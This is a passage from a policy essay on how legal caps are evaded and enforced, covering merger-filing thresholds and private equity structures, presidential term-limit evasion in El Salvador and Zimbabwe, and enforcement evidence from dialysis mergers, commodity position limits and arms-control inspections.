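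The researchers also measured the time between announcing a deal and completing it, since companies that file have to wait. For public buyers, the median delay rose as soon as deals passed the filing threshold of $50 million in 2005 dollars. For private equity buyers, it stayed at zero until about $200 million, where the company-size test stops applying. The exemption for new vehicles would produce this pattern. The difference remained after they accounted for each deal's industry and year.

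These data don't show how many of the unreported purchases combined competitors. But private equity firms made about 5,000 "add-on" purchases in 2022, up from fewer than 500 in 2001. In an add-on purchase, a company that the firm already manages buys another in the same or a similar industry.

In 2011 the agencies began requiring buyers to disclose some holdings of their "associates", meaning entities under the same management. The rule didn't change which deals buyers had to report, and it covered only associates with the same six-digit industry code as the company being bought. In 2021 the private equity firm TPG merged Thycotic and Centrify, which both sold software for controlling access to sensitive accounts. A market research firm had ranked both among the leaders in that field, but they had listed different industry codes in a government contracting database. If they also used those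 different codes in a merger filing, the rule would not have required TPG to disclose the overlap.

In 2020, the agencies proposed counting associates as part of the buyer, but the proposal lapsed. Asil and colleagues warn that it might have missed co-investment vehicles, which may have no management contract with the private equity firm. But the other three vehicles in the typical purchase together hold 72 percent, enough to pass the 50 percent test.

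In other areas of law, companies benefit from counting as one actor. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't illegally conspire with each other, and lower courts have extended this to majority-owned subsidiaries. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers two companies managed by one private equity firm. In *Are Private Equity Funds Liable for Anticompetitive Acquisitions?*, Asil, Ramos and colleagues argue that the doctrine should also count against private equity funds, because if a fund and its company are a single entity, the fund shares responsibility when the company buys competitors.

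### Beazer, Koppers and the rule against devices for avoidance

US merger law also has an anti-avoidance rule. If companies use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires officials to disregard it and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction". In one official example, the owner of 20 hardware stores agrees to sell them all to one buyer. To stay under the $50 million threshold, the two sign five $12 million contracts and complete them on five successive days, but officials would treat the contracts as one sale.

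The takeover of Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, shows how the rule can apply to a partnership. Until July 1987, the merger rules treated every partnership as its own ultimate parent entity. The FTC (1987) then adopted a new definition that attributed a partnership to any partner entitled to at least half its profits or assets.

Two months later the British construction company Beazer planned its purchase of Koppers, as the law firm HSF Kramer recounts. Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold then in force, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions. None of the three partners held half of the partnership, so it was its own ultimate parent. It did not meet the company-size test because it was new and had no balance sheet. The partnership bought enough Koppers shares to pass the threshold without filing. A filing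 would have alerted Koppers, because anyone who files to buy shares on the market must tell the company at the same time.

Beazer did file when a company it controlled made a public offer for Koppers, which closed in June 1988. In January 1989 it bought out the two institutions' Koppers shares on terms the partners had negotiated in advance. The government sued in 1992, arguing that the partnership was a device for avoidance, and Beazer settled for $760,000.

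### When a structure counts as avoidance

FTC staff look at why the parties chose a structure. They treat it as a device for avoidance if the benefit the parties wanted comes from avoiding or delaying a filing, but not if the parties wanted something unrelated, such as a tax saving, and escaped the filing only incidentally. Private equity structures that firms use for tax and fee reasons are therefore unlikely to count as devices for avoidance.

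The staff developed this approach after a 2016 deal between Canon and Toshiba. Toshiba wanted to record the sale of its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, which was too soon to get antitrust clearance. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a nonvoting share and options on the business, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares until clearance came. The agencies argued that Canon already owned the business because it bore the risk of loss and would receive any gains. Each company paid $2.5 million to settle. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want the money quickly, but it could get it in time only by delaying the filing.

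The law firm HSF Kramer favors a narrower reading. In its example, two companies each take 49 percent of a new company and give an unrelated investor the other 2 percent, so that nobody has half. HSF Kramer would call this avoidance, as in Beazer's case, if the two companies have secretly agreed to buy out the investor later. It would not call it avoidance if the investor is staying, even if the companies chose the structure to escape filing. It would also allow a buyer to set a price just under the threshold.

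The rule's wording gives both sides some support. The staff can point to the word "purpose". But the rule also requires officials to apply the law to the substance of the deal, and if the investor really will keep its 2 percent, the substance still requires no filing.

Nvidia's recent deal with Groq, a smaller chip company, has raised the same dispute. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired Groq's chief executive and main engineers. FTC staff have long held that a nonexclusive license is not an asset under the filing rules, and hiring people requires no filing either. Two senators suggested in March 2026 that Nvidia had used the arrangement to avoid review. HSF Kramer replies that Groq still operates and can license its technology to others, so the deal had real substance.

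### Fixed lines and tests of purpose

With a fixed threshold, a company can check its ownership records to see whether it has to file, and officials don't have to prove what anyone intended. A clear rule appealed to Judge Winter for the same reasons in the dispute over CSX's shares. But people who know the threshold can also arrange to stay below it. Beazer kept its own purchase $200,000 under the limit, and it took two partners to keep its share of the partnership below the threshold of one half.

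Lowering the threshold from 50 percent to 10 would have covered Beazer's partnership, but it would also group together many businesses that make their own decisions. The CFTC's exemptions reduce that problem, but they create more paperwork and factual disputes about who trades independently.

A test of purpose can cover schemes that the rule's writers did not foresee, but officials need evidence of motive, and honest companies may not know whether a deal breaks the rule. The Beazer and Canon cases both ended in settlements, so neither produced a contested ruling on what the rule means. The staff's position can also change. In 2003 the FTC staff said that special dividends, which can lower a company's value before a sale, would never count as avoidance devices, but they later withdrew that assurance.

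A fixed line and a purpose test work best together when the line covers ordinary cases and the test catches sham structures. A purpose test doesn't help when ordinary structures, such as private equity vehicles, fall outside the line for reasons unrelated to evasion. Fixing that gap requires changing which relationships count. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 850.219* (2024), part of the US rules on certain investments abroad, treats a fund's general partner and investment adviser as its parents, however little of it they own. Both roles normally appear in a fund's documents, so officials can identify who directs the fund without proving a motive.

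## Incumbents who change the limits that bind them

Beazer arranged its purchase of Koppers to fit the merger rules of 1987, but it could not rewrite those rules. A president whose party controls the legislature can often rewrite the limits on presidential power. If an actor only evades a cap, the rule stays in force and lawmakers can close the gap, but an actor who changes the cap makes the extra power lawful. Drafting the cap more precisely gives little protection against someone who can replace the text.

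### Sixty attempts to outstay a term limit

The survey by Versteeg and colleagues that counted six placeholder presidents also covers every other way of outstaying a limit. The researchers looked for attempts to stay in the 234 cases since 2000, across 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term ran out. A formal step, such as introducing an amendment or bringing a court case, always counted as an attempt. An informal proposal counted only if the president took concrete steps toward it and it caused public unrest. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia counted because he campaigned hard for an amendment, although he gave up the day before it was due in parliament. The survey excludes Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because only her supporters had suggested a third term.

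The researchers found 60 attempts, six of which would have helped a past or future president rather than the one in office. The paper says that about a third of presidents tried to stay, but 60 out of 234 is about a quarter. Its success percentages are also inconsistent in places, so the table gives counts instead of percentages.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
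| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder successor | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution, although nine leaders did so between 1870 and 1993, according to an earlier study. Most preferred an amendment, probably because it gives a longer stay in office a secure legal basis.

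All 16 proposed amendments that would have abolished the term limit passed, but only four of the 15 that would have added a term did. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because only very strong presidents try to abolish a limit, so the figures don't show that presidents improve their chances by seeking abolition instead of an extra term. These figures also depend on how they classified Malawi, where President Bakili Muluzi first tried to abolish the limit in 2002 and fell three votes short in parliament, then failed with a proposal for one extra term.

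The new-constitution strategy relies on the "blank slate" theory, that terms served under the old constitution do not count under the new one. Evo Morales won Bolivia's presidency in the 2005 election, and a new constitution in 2009 allowed two consecutive terms. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term did not count, so he could run again in 2014. The strategy's perfect success rate is slightly misleading because it includes Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal. A court let Wade run in 2012 on the same theory, but he lost the election.

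### Protests and courts

Fifteen of the 40 amendments failed, 12 of them because of popular resistance. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters burned part of the congress building after the Senate approved a second term for President Horacio Cartes, who then gave up the plan. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people protested against another term for Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. Some burned the parliament building, and the army made him resign.

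These cases are a good argument for broad opposition movements, but the survey probably overstates the share of failed attempts they make up, because it counted an informal plan as an attempt if it caused unrest but not if the president quietly dropped it. Protest also seems to work better when a president is already losing allies, as Compaoré was. In Cameroon in 2008, dozens of people died in riots that were partly over President Paul Biya's amendment to abolish term limits, which still passed.

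Courts stopped only one president, Álvaro Uribe of Colombia. Colombia's constitutional court had allowed an amendment that gave him a second term, but in 2010 it rejected a referendum on a third. The judges voted seven to two against the referendum for procedural faults, and five to four against it because the change would in effect replace the constitution. Uribe was very popular and could have called an assembly to write a new constitution, but he chose not to and left office.

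Courts far more often helped the president. They played some part in about 30 percent of the 40 successful attempts. Nicaragua's supreme court ruled in 2009 that term limits violated the right to equal participation in politics because they applied to presidents but not to legislators. Courts in Honduras and Bolivia later used similar arguments based on human rights treaties. Bolivian voters narrowly refused Morales another term in a 2016 referendum, but the next year the constitutional court ruled that he could run again.

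Other scholars have put more trust in courts. Versteeg and colleagues quote Samuel Issacharoff, who called the Colombian decision a "tremendous achievement", and David Landau, who wrote in 2013 that it had prevented a significant erosion of democracy. Both may be right about Colombia, but it may not be typical. Landau later concluded that such rulings had done little to protect term limits elsewhere in Latin America.

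Courts may also deter some presidents from trying to overstay, but the survey cannot measure this, because a president who was deterred appears in the data as one who left on time. The evidence that courts seldom stop presidents therefore covers only those who tried.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's 1983 constitution protected its ban on consecutive terms with six provisions. One took away the citizenship rights of anyone who promoted re-election, and another forbade amending the rules on presidential alternation. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, describes how the government of President Nayib Bukele got around all six.

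On May 1, 2021, El Salvador's legislature removed every judge of the constitutional chamber and appointed new ones the same day, without following the selection procedure in the constitution. Four months later the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again, because the ban on reelection applied only to the previous president. President Nayib Bukele won a second term, which began in June 2024, but the ruling still barred him from a third in a row.

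The legislature then loosened the amendment rule. Previously, one legislature had to adopt an amendment and the next had to ratify it, so voters could intervene at the election in between. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature do both, and its successor ratified the change in January 2025. The new text still prohibited changes to the rules on re-election.

On July 31, 2025, the legislature voted 57 to 3 to change those rules anyway, in less than four hours. It removed the ban on consecutive terms, lengthened terms from five years to six and abolished the second round of presidential elections. It also cut Bukele's current term from five years to three, so the next presidential election will be in 2027, according to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025).

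Six provisions were not enough partly because, by the time the legislature broke the ban on amendments, it had already replaced the judges who could have struck down the new rules. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2021 that indefinite re-election is contrary to representative democracy, but its opinion was not binding.

Public opinion is hard to read. Olmedo cites figures showing that 67 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in the president, but 58 percent thought they might suffer for criticizing him or the government.

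### Zimbabwe in 2026

Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution allowed a president two five-year terms, so Emmerson Mnangagwa had to leave office in 2028. On July 7, 2026, he signed an amendment that lengthens terms to seven years and postpones the election to 2030 (Human Rights Watch, *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President’s Term*, 2026). Members of parliament, instead of voters, will choose the president. The bill won 216 votes in the National Assembly, 29 more than the required two-thirds (The Zimbabwean, *ConCourt reserves judgment in Kawa and Machingura challenge to CAB3*, 2026).

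The first dispute is over whether Mnangagwa can benefit from the amendment. Under section 328(7) of the constitution, an amendment extending the time a person may hold an office does not apply to people who already held it. *Rewriting Presidential Tenure* (Jain, 2026) reports that supporters think the amendment respects the constitution because it keeps the two-term limit. But section 328(1) defines a term-limit provision as one that "limits the length of time" a person may hold a public office. *The Constitutional Court now needs to uphold and protect Zimbabwe's supreme law* (Mbofana, 2026) argues that this covers the length of each term as well as the number of terms, which is the better reading on the wording alone.

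The amendment's wording implies that the bar is an obstacle. It extends the sitting president's term "notwithstanding" the rule about serving officeholders, according to The Zimbabwean's *MDC petitions ConCourt to nullify Mnangagwa term extension* (2026). Lovemore Madhuku, a lawyer for the challengers, said Parliament told the court that this word overrode section 328 (quoted in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe*, 2026). If a court accepts that argument, any two-thirds majority could escape the bar by adding the same word.

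The second dispute is over whether the amendment needs a referendum, which the constitution requires for changes to its Declaration of Rights. The MDC, an opposition party, and two war veterans say that abolishing the direct election of presidents changes the voting rights in that declaration, even if the amendment does so by rewriting a different section. The state says it followed the proper process, according to The Zimbabwean's *Constitutional Court postpones MDC, war veterans’ CAB3 challenges* (2026).

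Zimbabwe's Constitutional Court has not settled either dispute. *CAB3 lawsuits crumble* (Munyoro, 2026) reported that in June the court threw out one challenge because the bill was still before parliament. The court rejected another that month, finding that no specific legal duty had required Mnangagwa to stay out of cabinet discussions of the bill. In November it heard three challenges to the signed amendment and reserved judgment. It postponed the cases of the MDC and the war veterans to January 2027, according to allAfrica.

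One of the November challengers objects that parliament added about ten provisions without the required public consultation, including some that expand the Constitutional Court. Human Rights Watch documented attacks on opponents of the amendment and arbitrary arrests, and reported violence at the public hearings.

### Repairs and the people who must enforce them

Constitution writers have tried several ways to protect a term limit from the president it binds. Each works only if someone is willing and able to refuse the president.

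| Protection | Who has to act | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Clause that nobody may amend | Judges, and officials who obey them | The legislature broke it in El Salvador; Niger's president replaced the court |
| Referendum for changes to term limits | Voters | Voters approved the change in Rwanda |
| Ratification by the next legislature | Voters at the election in between | El Salvador's legislatures abolished the requirement |
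| Bar on benefits to the incumbent | Judges | Undecided in Zimbabwe |
| Ban on consecutive terms only | The president, who must be willing to wait | Putin waited; Bukele did not |

In 2009, President Mamadou Tandja of Niger sought a referendum to give himself three more years in office, which an unamendable clause in the constitution barred. The constitutional court ruled against him, but he dissolved parliament, replaced the judges and governed by decree. He won the referendum, which the opposition boycotted, and the army overthrew him in February 2010. The clause did not stop him from staying past his term, but it made the breach obvious to the unions, opposition parties and foreign governments that turned against him.

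Some constitutions have two-tier rules that make term limits harder to amend than other provisions. In Rwanda, an ordinary amendment needs three-quarters of each legislative chamber, and an amendment on presidential terms also needs a referendum. In 2015 more than 98 percent of voters approved a change that could keep Paul Kagame in office until 2034. The referendum was little protection against a president who faced almost no organized opposition. Bolivia's voters refused to loosen their president's term limit, but a court later allowed him to run again, so a referendum protects a limit only if the courts will not remove it.

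High thresholds also protect whichever rule is already in place. When Togo had no term limit, the need for approval by four-fifths of the legislature frustrated attempts to restore one.

Separate votes in two chambers help most when different parties control them, but the delay between the votes can also help. In Paraguay, the opposition organized protests after the Senate voted but before the other chamber could, and that chamber later rejected the amendment.

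Unlike a high threshold for amendment, a rule that bars incumbents from benefiting from a change to term limits removes the president's personal reason to seek one. Its strength still depends on the court that applies it. Burundi lengthened presidential terms from five years to seven in 2018 but left the sitting president's term alone. Rwanda did the opposite when it reduced the limit for future presidents to two five-year terms but gave Kagame an extra seven-year term before that limit applied to him.

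Judges from outside the country are harder for a president to replace. The Caribbean Court of Justice is the final court of appeal for Guyana, and in 2018 it reversed a Guyanese ruling that would have let former president Bharrat Jagdeo run again. Of the six attempts in the survey to get around term limits through the courts, only this one failed. But Jagdeo was out of office at the time, so the case doesn't show whether a sitting president would have obeyed.

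Dixon and Landau's proposal to ban only consecutive terms is meant to make presidents more willing to leave, so that fewer need to be stopped. A Mo Ibrahim Foundation prize for African leaders who governed well and left on time has a similar aim. Neither requires a court to confront a president. But El Salvador already allowed former presidents to return after two full terms out of office, and the prospect of returning after ten years did not satisfy Bukele. Presidents may also fear for themselves and their families after they leave, and what happened to the dos Santos family in Angola gives them reason to.

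### Leaving a treaty and lobbying over a threshold

States can usually free themselves from a treaty by leaving it. Any signatory could end the Washington naval treaty from the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty's limit had been 35,000. Unlike a president who abolishes a term limit, Japan also freed its rivals. Britain and the United States had two years' warning, and both began new battleships in 1937.

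Companies can lobby legislators to loosen the caps that bind them. From 2010, US law placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise that threshold, as many other bankers did. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank had grown to about $209 billion by the end of 2022, and it failed the following March. Under the original threshold the bank would have faced the stricter rules, though they might not have saved it.

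## Detection and enforcement

Silicon Valley Bank openly asked Congress for a looser threshold, but many other actors got past a cap because no official noticed. A common explanation for why caps fail is that enforcers miss most breaches or don't punish the ones they see. This explains a great deal about small mergers but very little about presidents who outstay their term limits. If it explains most failures, better reporting and larger fines would repair most caps.

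### Information, staff, penalties and willingness

An enforcer needs information about a breach, staff to investigate it, a penalty larger than the actor's gain, and the willingness to act. For an actor that weighs gains against risks, a cap deters a breach if

$$d\times w\times F>G.$$

Here $d$ is the chance that the enforcer learns of the breach, $w$ is the chance that it then punishes the breach, $F$ is the penalty, and $G$ is the gain from the breach. Information raises $d$, while staff and willingness raise $w$.

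Suppose a breach brings in $1 million. If the enforcer learns of half of all breaches and punishes half of those ($w = 0.5$), the fine must exceed $4 million to deter the breach. If it learns of only one in twenty and still punishes half of those, the fine must exceed $40 million. A larger fine can therefore make up for poor detection, as long as the actor can pay it. But if the enforcer never punishes the breaches it learns of, $w$ is zero, and neither larger fines nor better information will deter anyone.

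### Dialysis clinics and the filing duty

The best evidence on information comes from Wollmann's study of American dialysis clinics, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*. From 1996 to 2017 about 4,000 clinics changed hands, and companies had to report only about half of these purchases to the government. The FTC prevented around 300 of the purchases by making the companies sell the clinics in question to someone else (a divestiture), which is its usual response when it objects to part of a dialysis deal.

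When purchases were reported, the FTC almost never required a divestiture if the buyer had no competing clinic nearby. According to a 2021 draft by Wollmann, it required one in nearly 75 percent of reported purchases that would have added about 2,000 points to the local HHI, and in almost 90 percent of those that would have concentrated a market most. For exempt purchases, the rate stayed near zero even when the deal created a local monopoly.

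Studies of evasion usually cover only the cases that somebody found. Wollmann's study largely avoids this problem because Medicare records who owns each clinic, whether or not the FTC looked at the purchase. Merger filings are confidential, so he inferred which deals were reportable from the number of clinics the seller owned. Public records confirmed a filing for 99 percent of the purchases he classed as reportable and fewer than 1 percent of those he classed as exempt.

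Among reported deals, the divestiture rate did not rise with deal size. This suggests that FTC staff do not ignore small deals, so they probably did not know about the exempt deals and pass over them as too small. A filing also lets the FTC act before the businesses combine, so the gap in divestiture rates reflects the value of advance notice as well as the value of knowing about a deal at all.

Patient survival fell and hospitalization rose only after exempt purchases that greatly increased market concentration. After reported purchases, quality of care did not depend on how much the deal as first proposed would have increased concentration, presumably because the FTC had already removed the harmful parts.

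Wollmann estimates that a duty to report every dialysis purchase in those years would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost $10 million. The model behind these figures assumes that the FTC would have treated exempt purchases as it treated reported ones with similar effects on the HHI. It also assumes that companies would not have proposed mergers that the FTC was very likely to block, so the agency would not have spent money fighting them. The model then predicts how much the added competition would have improved survival, and converts the extra years of life into dollars.

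The dollar amounts depend on such choices. The 2021 draft put the benefits at $3.6 billion to $4.7 billion and the cost at no more than about $49 million. But in both versions, the benefits are at least 70 times the cost.

The cost covers only the FTC's work, not what companies would have spent on filings, but including that spending is unlikely to reverse the result. $2.1 billion spread over roughly 2,000 exempt purchases is about $1 million per clinic, and a typical clinic was worth only about $4 million.

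The result is less certain to hold for the whole economy. Reportable deals make up around 15 to 20 percent of American deal activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 reported deals in the year to September 2026. If companies had to report every deal, the agencies might receive 13,000 to 17,000 filings a year, most of them for harmless deals. Without more staff, many would go unread. Wollmann suggests a simpler form for small deals. California, New York, Illinois and several other states have created their own, narrower notice programs for health care.

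### The dispute over the US merger form

American regulators and companies also disagree about how much a merger filing should contain. In October 2024, the FTC voted unanimously for a longer form with about 20 new categories of information, though the size thresholds for filing stayed the same. The form required companies to disclose who could influence the merged company's decisions, which would have revealed more about private equity structures. It also required them to disclose certain acquisitions from the previous five years, which would have helped staff spot a series of small purchases.

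The new form took effect on February 10, 2025. Several business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck it down. The FTC appealed, but in March the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force in the meantime. Companies have since gone back to the old form, although they may still use the new one.

The appeals court has paused the appeal until December 31, 2026, so that the agencies can review public comments on a possible replacement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review* (2026) reported that the agencies aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of the year, and warned that the uncertainty could last well into 2027.

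The main objection to the new form is its cost. The FTC estimated that it raised the average time to prepare a filing from 37 hours to 105 (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin 2026, *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules*). The judge cited an official estimate of $139.3 million a year in extra fees and staff time, or about $69,000 for each of the 2,006 deals reported in fiscal 2025. Most of that expense would fall on companies whose mergers raise no concerns, since 92 percent of reported deals lead to no investigation.

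The judge also found little evidence of a benefit. The FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the old form had missed and the new one would have stopped. It relied on a study of price increases after hospital mergers, but the agencies had investigated every merger in that study in depth, so the judge concluded that the old form had worked in those cases, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

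The FTC replies that the nearly 50-year-old form does not give it enough information to review modern deals. It expected the new form to help staff clear harmless mergers sooner and ask for fewer documents when reviewing the others. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, had criticized the first proposal, but he called the final version a "lawful improvement over the status quo". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges FTC to Vigorously Defend Rule Revising Merger Filing Form* describes a consensus that the old form is outdated.

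Neither side has strong evidence on how many harmful mergers a longer form would catch. In its rule, the FTC cited Wollmann's finding that enforcement falls by about 90 percent without premerger review. But that finding compares deals with a filing to deals without one, so it supports requiring more filings rather than longer ones. The judge's demand for an example is hard to meet because the agencies seldom re-examine mergers they have cleared. A study of prices after mergers that the agencies cleared without investigation would be much better evidence than the hospital study. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) asks the public for data and examples of harmful deals that escaped closer review.

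### Fines and profits

A longer form also helps only if companies fill it in honestly. The Justice Department accused the private equity firm KKR of submitting incomplete or inaccurate filings for at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR had altered some documents, left out others and failed to file for at least two deals. In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the filing law, according to *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). The settlement still needed a judge's approval in early December.

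KKR disputes the department's account and has disclosed that outside law firms would reimburse the penalty. If they do, the largest fine in the law's history would cost KKR little or nothing. The fine might still improve future filings, because law firms that expect to pay for mistakes will check their clients' documents more carefully.

Violations of commodity position limits are easier to detect, at least for exchange-traded contracts, because the exchange can see each trader's position. In January 2026, for example, the exchange operator CME found that a retail trader held 332.7 feeder cattle contracts when the limit was 300, according to FX News Group's *CME Group fines retail trader for alleged position limit violations*. It is harder to tell whether the fines exceed the profits from violations.

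In September 2024, the CFTC (2024) fined Aspire Commodities, an energy trading firm, $800,000 for breaking limits on natural gas contracts seven times in two years. Two exchanges had each let Aspire hold 8,000 extra cash-settled contracts, on condition that it stayed out of the physical-delivery contract during that contract's last three trading days. Without this condition, a trader could push up the price of the delivery contract and profit on a much larger number of cash-settled ones. The fine averaged about $114,000 per breach, but the CFTC's announcement does not give Aspire's profit.

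An Australian investment manager paid a $150,000 fine for holding 874 platinum contracts when the limit was 500, according to FindKnowDo's *Investment Management Firm Fined for Violating Platinum Futures Position Limits*. Each contract covers 50 ounces, so the 374 extra contracts covered 18,700 ounces. If the price had moved about $8 an ounce in the firm's favor, which is less than 1 percent at a price of $1,000, the profit on the extra contracts would have matched the fine. The firm could equally have lost money, so this shows only that the fine was small compared with what was at stake.

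In 2025 the CFTC turned its attention to fraud, manipulation and harm to retail customers, and merged nine specialized enforcement teams into two. By February 2026, only one of its five commissioner seats was filled, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement* (2026). A trader can exceed a position limit without deceiving anyone, so position-limit cases may now get less attention.

### Arms treaties with and without inspectors

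Under New START, the United States and Russia learned far more about each other's nuclear forces than either could have learned alone. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be visits to operating bases, where the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which a satellite cannot do.

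Inspecting even a small sample of missiles makes cheating risky. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, and inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random. The chance that they would miss every altered missile in the first year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. Within five years, that chance would rise to more than 99 percent.

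The pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020, after the two sides had carried out 328. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, and when it suspended the treaty in February 2023, it also stopped exchanging data. The United States responded by withholding its own data. American officials could still suspect that Russia had gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024, but they could no longer open a missile to check, because inspections depended on the inspected country's consent.

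The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors, so governments depended on spies, published figures and luck. In August 1936, an explosion damaged the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia*, which put in at the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. British staff examined the hull and worked out that the ship was well over the 10,000-ton limit. But the treaty gave Britain no penalty to impose, so it could only protest, build more ships or leave the treaty.

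Navies also gained less from false reporting than from leaving the treaties. Germany declared its Admiral Hipper-class heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they weighed about 14,000, or 40 percent more. The *Yamato*, which Japan began building after it openly left the treaties, was more than 70 percent over the former treaty limit for battleships. Inspectors could have exposed the cruisers' true weight, but they could not have prevented Japan from leaving.

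### Breaches that everyone can see

Presidents who stay past the end of their terms rarely hide it. The attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted involved bills, court cases, elections and public campaigns. Everyone in El Salvador could see that Bukele was running again. His allies in the legislature had appointed the judges who could have stopped him, so more information would not have made a difference.

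Landowners in India could hide land from the ceilings by registering it in other people's names. This could mislead an official who looked only at the land register, but officials who wanted to know the real owner could have asked the neighbors. In 1973 a task force of India's Planning Commission blamed the poor results of land reform chiefly on a lack of political will. West Bengal's success in finding hidden land under its leftist governments supports that view. The state still needed information, but it could collect it easily once the government was willing.

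One way to test whether poor detection is what makes a cap ineffective is to ask what would happen if every breach became public tomorrow. The FTC would probably challenge many more dialysis mergers, since it already challenges most of the comparable ones it hears about. A trader over a position limit would face an order to sell and a fine, though the fine might not exceed the profit. A country whose rival exceeded a warhead limit could do little except add warheads of its own. A president who controls the courts and the army would still stay in office.

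An enforcer that acts on good information today may not stay independent. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the US Supreme Court recently weakened the FTC's independence, leaving it as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is. If a president ordered both agencies to leave a merger alone, they would not challenge it even if the filing were complete and honest.

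## What caps achieve and what they cost

Merger files show which deals the FTC stopped, but not how many companies dropped a plan because they expected the FTC to object. Histories of evasion have a similar gap. They describe the president who stayed past a term limit and the landowner who put surplus land in a servant's name, but rarely mention the presidents who left on time or the landowners who gave up their surplus. A long list of evasions shows that people can evade a cap, but not how often they do or what would have happened without the cap.

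### Compliance, deterrence and the final aim

Compliance is the share of actors at the limit who stay within it. Measuring compliance requires a list of everyone who reached the limit, including those who did nothing remarkable.

Deterrence is the number of actors who would have exceeded the limit without the cap. Measuring it requires comparing capped actors with similar actors who faced no cap, as Wollmann did with the 2001 increase in the US merger threshold.

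A cap's effect on its final aim is the change it causes in the problem it was meant to address, such as rural poverty or unstable prices. Estimating this effect also requires a comparison with and without the cap, but researchers have to measure the problem itself, because an actor can obey a cap and do the same harm in another way.

Neither the rate of compliance with a term limit nor a list of the presidents who broke it shows how many the limit deterred. Suppose 100 presidents reach a limit and ten stay on anyway, so compliance is 90 percent. The limit deterred 30 presidents if 40 would have stayed without it, but none if only those ten ever wanted to stay.

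### How often leaders obey term limits

*Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) compares the terms that constitutions allowed with the time that leaders served, beginning in 1875. Of 644 heads of state under a limit, 45 percent left before reaching it, 44 percent left on time and 11 percent overstayed. Most of those who left early lost an election or fell in a coup or similar upheaval, so they never had to decide whether to obey the limit.

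The researchers found that of the 352 leaders who had served all the time they were allowed, 89 tried to stay and 71 succeeded, which puts compliance at about 80 percent. Versteeg and colleagues found a similar rate in their survey of presidents since 2000.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates how many leaders really gave up power. It counts Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, as leaving on time in 1938, when he stepped down in favor of his vice president. He later took the presidency back, then handed it to his brother in 1952.

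High compliance also doesn't prove that the legal limit caused it. The US Constitution had no presidential term limit until 1951, yet no president before Franklin Roosevelt served more than two terms. George Washington started the custom, and voters and parties helped keep it. Theodore Roosevelt sought another term in 1912, after nearly eight years in office, and lost. If the Twenty-Second Amendment, which set the limit, had dated from 1789, it would have appeared to work perfectly for 150 years.

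Term limits can also provoke the kind of crisis they are meant to prevent. In 42 of the 71 successful overstays, the leader replaced, suspended or ignored the constitution, or the method is unclear. Ginsburg and colleagues treat these 42 cases as severe breaks in the constitutional order. They account for about one in eight of the leaders who reached a limit, but some of those leaders might have dismantled their constitutions even without one.

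A fixed term limit also removes good leaders along with bad ones. Suppose being in office adds 10 percentage points to a president's vote, and changing the limit takes a two-thirds vote in a referendum. A president with 62 percent support would win even without that advantage, but must still leave because 62 percent is too little to change the limit. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest raising the share of the vote that a president needs for each further term, for example to 55 percent for a third. They admit that this could cause a crisis of its own if a president seeking a third term won 53 percent and supporters refused to accept defeat.

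### Mayors in their last term

At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, Gouverneur Morris warned that a president limited to one short term would be tempted to get rich quickly. Brazil later became a good place to test this idea. Its mayors can serve at most two terms in a row, so a first-term mayor has a reason to please voters that a second-term mayor lacks. The federal government also audits municipalities at random, so a mayor's reputation for corruption doesn't affect the chance of an audit.

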